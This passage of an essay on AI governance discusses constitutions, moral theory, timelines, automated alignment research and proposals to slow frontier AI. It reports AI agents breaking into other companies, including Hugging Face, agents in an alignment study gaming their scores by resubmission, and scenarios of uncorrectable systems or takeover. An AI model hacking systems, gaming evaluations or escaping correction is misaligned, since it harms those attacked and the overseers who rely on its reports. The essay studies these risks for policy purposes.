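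The experiments with written characters and with the public's principles support only the claim that what people write in such a document can change a model's behaviour. Neither experiment compared a text by philosophers with one by engineers who had thought carefully. A company could make that comparison by training two copies of a model, one on each text, and giving each copy the same situations in which breaking a rule would be to its advantage.

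Publishing a constitution doesn't guarantee good conduct. The break-ins by Claude models began as early as April 2026, three months after Anthropic published the new version. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the constitution failed or prevented something worse.

### The case for more

Hetan Shah wants much more joint work. He is chief executive of the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences in Britain. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Shah (2026) argues that the hardest problems in AI now concern deployment, institutions and legitimacy rather than what the technology can do. He wants people from these disciplines to help shape a technology throughout, instead of adding some ethics at the end.

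Shah's best example is Care.data, a British project to link patients' records from their family doctors with hospital data. Its supporters thought it so obviously good that they hardly consulted the public, and the project collapsed. Shah fears the same could happen to AI. In a survey by King's College London, 41% of people said they were afraid of AI, and only 7% expected society to share its benefits fairly.

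Care.data is good evidence that a useful technology can fail because people don't trust those who run it. It is less relevant to loss of control, where the danger may come from a technology that people have accepted too readily. Shah cites the AI agents that hacked into other companies as a reason for public concern. Public consultation would not have isolated those agents, but a social scientist who studies how organisations overlook warnings might have helped.

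Shah also reports that the Academy and a public research council have placed fellows in Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and elsewhere in government. This is the kind of joint work he recommends, but he doesn't describe anything it has achieved. He asks funders to reserve some of their AI money for "the human questions". An academy that represents these disciplines would naturally favour such funding, so a funder should ask what the earlier fellows accomplished.

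### When the theory is the danger

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a future full of blissful AI systems. If such systems could be happier than people and far more numerous, a theory that adds up well-being impartially might favour them over us.

A small example shows how the reasoning could work. Suppose a cautious plan guarantees human survival and 100 units of well-being. A bolder plan would produce 1,000 units if it succeeded, but has a chance p of killing everyone and producing nothing. Someone who cares only about the expected total will choose the bolder plan whenever

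1,000 × (1 − p) > 100

which is to say, whenever the chance of extinction is below 90%. If the AI systems would go on flourishing after people had died out, she might accept extinction as a certainty. Many utilitarians would resist this, since they allow for the possibility that their theory is wrong, or expect terrible results from anyone who gambles with other people's lives. But the danger doesn't depend on malice or stupidity. She could be kind and reason correctly from her premises.

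Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control, but employees releasing systems that could take over because they believe human control would sacrifice too much future happiness. The story is coherent, but he has little evidence that anyone would do this. He points to friendships, marriages and hiring that connect Anthropic's leaders with effective altruism, but we can't infer from these what a person would do in such a case. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also cites an estimate by Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us. This estimate would be alarming if a survey confirmed it.

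The Economist's account of the constitution also complicates Hendrycks's case. Rules that hold even against the greater good would be an odd choice for utilitarians trying to shape Claude to suit their theory, and the text is full of them. Hendrycks could answer that he fears what the employees might do as well as what they write, and that rules for the model don't constrain its makers.

Hendrycks's own remedy draws on more theory. He recommends that AI systems follow common-sense morality, and proposes "Eigenism", the view that each individual should weigh others' well-being according to how closely connected they are to that individual. This fits how parents feel about their children, but it could also excuse someone who cares less about people of another race because she feels less connected to them. An AI system that applied the rule to itself might find that it was more closely connected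 to its copies than to any human. Hendrycks would want to rule that out, but he would need to explain how the view could do so.

He also thinks the government should eventually block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies. Officials would then have to judge which moral beliefs disqualify someone from a job, a power they could easily misuse. It would be safer to limit what any employee can do alone, whatever she believes, for example by requiring several people to approve a model's release, as banks do with payments.

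Hendrycks's warning matters even if he is wrong about the people he names. Critch argued that a technical advance helps or harms depending on who uses it, and the same is true of a moral theory. A philosopher may stop engineers from building in a crude idea of welfare, or give them a sophisticated reason to override everyone else. Before training a model on the theory of a philosopher it has hired, a company should therefore ask people who reject that theory to look for cases where following it would be disastrous.

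## Which work should come first when time is short

Looking for disastrous cases before training a model delays the training, as does any other theoretical work that has to come first. How much the delay matters depends on how much time is left. It helps to treat the order of work as a scheduling problem. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose engineers need four years to learn how to reliably give an AI system its aims and check that it keeps to them, and scholars need six years to work out which aims it should have and who may change them. Suppose also that in five years somebody will switch on a system that people can no longer correct. Both groups should finish before then.

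| Plan | Years needed | Ready in 5 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first | 6 + 4 = 10 | No |
| Parallel work | 6, the longer of the two | No |
| Parallel work with an even chance of two years' rework | 6 + ½ × 2 = 7 on average | No |
| A one-year interim agreement, then technical work | 1 + 4 = 5 | Yes, just |

The engineers might have to redo their work if they built a system that can only maximise a total and the scholars then decided that it must respect rights. That plan would take either six or eight years, which is too late in both cases.

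Only the interim agreement meets the deadline, and it leaves no time to spare. Engineers could finish up to a year early by starting straight away instead of waiting for the agreement. Even if the agreement made their first year's work useless, they could start again and still finish in year five. They would probably keep most of that work, because much technical research can begin before anyone chooses values.

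Missing the deadline is also worse under some plans than others. After five years of parallel work, researchers would have a finished method and most of a theory. Somebody would then have to choose the system's aims in a hurry, so this plan would also end with an interim agreement, but one nobody had prepared. If theory came first, the theory would be just as unfinished, and researchers would have no way to make a machine follow it.

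When time is short, the question therefore changes from whether safety research needs theory to how little theory is enough. A year is too short to settle what a city owes its homeless residents, but it may be long enough to agree that a caseworker can overrule the housing system and that the council can change the ranking later. Even people who would leave most moral questions to a long reflection need this kind of agreement about the systems they use in the meantime.

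### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements *incompletely theorised*, because people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software, to cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They think these agreements suit problems that need action before the underlying dispute is likely to be resolved, and they mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one achievement that such agreements made possible.

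Suppose three members of a city council vote for a rule that bars an AI system from removing a household from the housing list until a caseworker has reviewed the file. One thinks the system makes too many mistakes, another thinks a person should make such decisions however good the system is, and the third wants to protect caseworkers' jobs. They might argue for years about whose reason is right, but engineers can start building the review step tomorrow. In Rawls's overlapping consensus, people also agree for different reasons, but they agree on principles, not just on a procedure.

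Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know where they will disagree. If the system became more accurate than the caseworkers, the first member would want to drop the review and the second would want to keep it.

An agreement can also be too vague. If the council resolved only to use AI responsibly, it would end the discussion without telling anyone what to do. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome and advise people to agree on concrete policies. An interim agreement therefore needs at least enough content for an engineer to tell whether a system violates it, which partly answers the question of how little theory is enough.

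A more serious objection is that an interim agreement may lock in bad terms. Stix and Maas accept that people who hurry to adopt one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led all of them to prefer another. Inertia makes this worse, because after five years the city will have bought software that assumes a review and hired officials whose jobs depend on it. Stix and Maas recommend acting early partly because a new field becomes more rigid as it ages, but that rigidity is equally a reason to fear a hasty choice.

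It would help if the rule expired after three years unless the council renewed it, because its defenders would have to argue for it again. But this works only for decisions that a later council can reverse. The release of a system that people can't correct can't be reversed, so an agreement to release one would need much more theory behind it than a rule about paperwork.

Some evidence suggests that people with different training can agree in time to influence policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists together opposed the development of anti-ballistic missile systems. According to Stix and Maas, they kept to a few concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and contributed to the 1972 arms control treaty. This is one of only three historical cases in their paper, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

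### Forecasts that differ by decades

The five-year deadline was invented, and forecasters disagree widely about the real one. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

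Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Institute asked about AI that outperforms a leading professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. None of these forecasts is about a system that people can't correct, which might arrive earlier or later than any of the forecast dates. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

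Suppose we keep the invented durations, start work in December 2026, and treat each date as the deadline.

- *August 2028*: even the technical work is more than two years late. People would have to make do with partial methods or find a way to move the deadline.
- *October 2032*: the interim plan finishes with ten months to spare, and parallel work finishes at about the deadline.
- *2047 or later*: every plan fits, and theory first leaves a decade over.

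Nobody knows which date is right, so a sensible planner would compare how badly each plan fails if she has guessed wrong. Let having no safe method at the deadline cost 100 units, and being stuck with a bad interim agreement cost 20. If the chance of a short deadline is 30%, theory first has an expected cost of 30. The interim plan costs at most 20, even if bad terms are certain to stick. If the chance is only 5%, theory first costs 5, and the interim plan is better only if the chance of getting stuck is below

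5 / 20 = 25%

Someone who believes the long forecasts can still support an interim agreement, but has more reason to insist that people can change it. Scholars should keep working on a better theory in either case, because it will be useful only once it is finished.

### AI systems that do safety research

The four years for technical work may also be too many, because AI systems have begun to do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

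Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, which the other agents could see. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. This mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that failed completely on one test got zero overall.

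The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

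Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on problems of this kind. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model, though the team has published its code so that others can check the work.

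In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This trial is closer to the situation that matters, in which people use one generation of AI to make the next one safe.

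The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

Suppose agents like these cut the technical work from four years to two. Theory first would then take eight years and the interim plan three. Parallel work would still take six, because it would have to wait for the scholars. Faster research might also bring the deadline closer. If the deadline moved from five years to three, again only the interim plan would meet it, and reaching the agreement would take a third of the available time instead of a fifth.

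### Can theory and institutions keep pace?

AI can also help scholars, for instance by searching the literature or finding objections to an argument. But the agents made progress because a program could score every attempt, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that researchers can measure this way. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of justice, as Wei Dai would point out.

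Somebody also had to choose the tests. The study counts a model as socially biased if a person's demographic group drives what the model writes about her. Someone who thinks fairness sometimes requires attention to past discrimination would want a different test, and the agents would work toward passing that one just as quickly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may damage abilities they didn't measure. As the technical work gets faster, a mistake in the choice of test does more harm before anyone notices it.

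They also expect the easy progress to slow down. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers can't run hundreds of experiments on such faults in a weekend. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares slow institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By contrast, he writes, AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

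Legislators can reduce the problem by choosing rules that don't depend on what AI can do in a particular year, as Stix and Maas recommend. For example, a duty to report any break-in by an AI agent would make sense for both weak and strong models. But some of the slowness is deliberate, because a fair procedure has to give people time to take part. Even if an AI system drafted a housing rule in a minute, residents would still need months to hear the arguments and work out what they think.

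### Asking for more time

If theory and institutions can't speed up enough, the other option is to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the American government to help build the means to do this if it ever became necessary. The statement's text in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) calls for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools".

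The lab employees who signed the open letter were not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for preparing early, because companies and governments that have laid no groundwork will be unable to coordinate when they need to. OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies gain 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever its rival does, a company gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 1 each. A fine of 2 for racing would change this. If the rival slowed down, a company would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If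 the rival raced, it would get −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. But the fine requires a way to find out who is racing and someone with the authority to impose it.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He gave two reasons for the change of pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

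Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In the scheduling example, one more year would let parallel work finish on time if none of it had to be redone, but only the scholars would need that year because the engineers would already have finished. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wants companies to put more effort into careful operation, alignment, interpretability and testing. He also welcomes more time for public deliberation, though companies have less reason to pay for that.

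### Objections to the September plan

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that racing is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and he thinks every part of the plan would benefit the company. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

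The fine in the example shows why this is a good objection to relying on volunteers. It is a weaker objection to the whole plan, because Amodei also called on governments to require the evaluators at other companies. The two men disagree more about whether to trust Anthropic than about whether to involve the law.

Governments were reluctant to help. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump refused to help, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed an accord that recommends some similar steps, but it is voluntary.

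Elon Musk supported Amodei, but in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he says that research is unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would give schools and employers more time to adapt. It would do less to prevent loss of control, which can happen before any customer is involved, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

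### How much time would a waiting period buy?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies might be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though this period may grow. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

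We can estimate what such waits would do to the invented deadline. Suppose the dangerous system will arrive after a fixed number of model generations, and that a generation now takes 120 days. With a wait of *w* days, a deadline of five years becomes

5 × (120 + *w*) / 120

| Wait | Deadline | Plans that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | Interim agreement |
| 14 days | 5.6 years | Interim agreement |
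| 60 days | 7.5 years | Also parallel work, if it needs no rework |
| 90 days | 8.75 years | Also parallel work with rework |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own wait changes nothing. The legal wait might allow enough time to develop a proper theory, but no wait on the list is long enough to do theory first. Even this is optimistic, because engineers would keep working during a wait, and a 60-day wait would therefore delay progress by less than 60 days. And if one company waits while its rivals don't, the deadline depends on the rivals' progress.

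Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, also told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that approving models one at a time can work at all, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do. A company could then continue dangerously with official approval.

Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay. But he observes that the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only in the face of imminent catastrophe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that the embedded evaluators, who have started work, aren't getting the full access the companies promised, partly because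 the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders can check both criticisms over the coming year by watching which bills Anthropic supports and what the evaluators say about their access.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. If every country did the same, there would be time to do even the theoretical work first, but if only the United States did, the time available would depend on how quickly its rivals developed AI.

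Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI could bring great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful because such a pause would remove the first reason but not the other two. Delay would still postpone the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a ten-year pause could mean many more such deaths. Legislators who vote on a ban must weigh those deaths against a reduced chance of catastrophe, without six years of theory to guide them.
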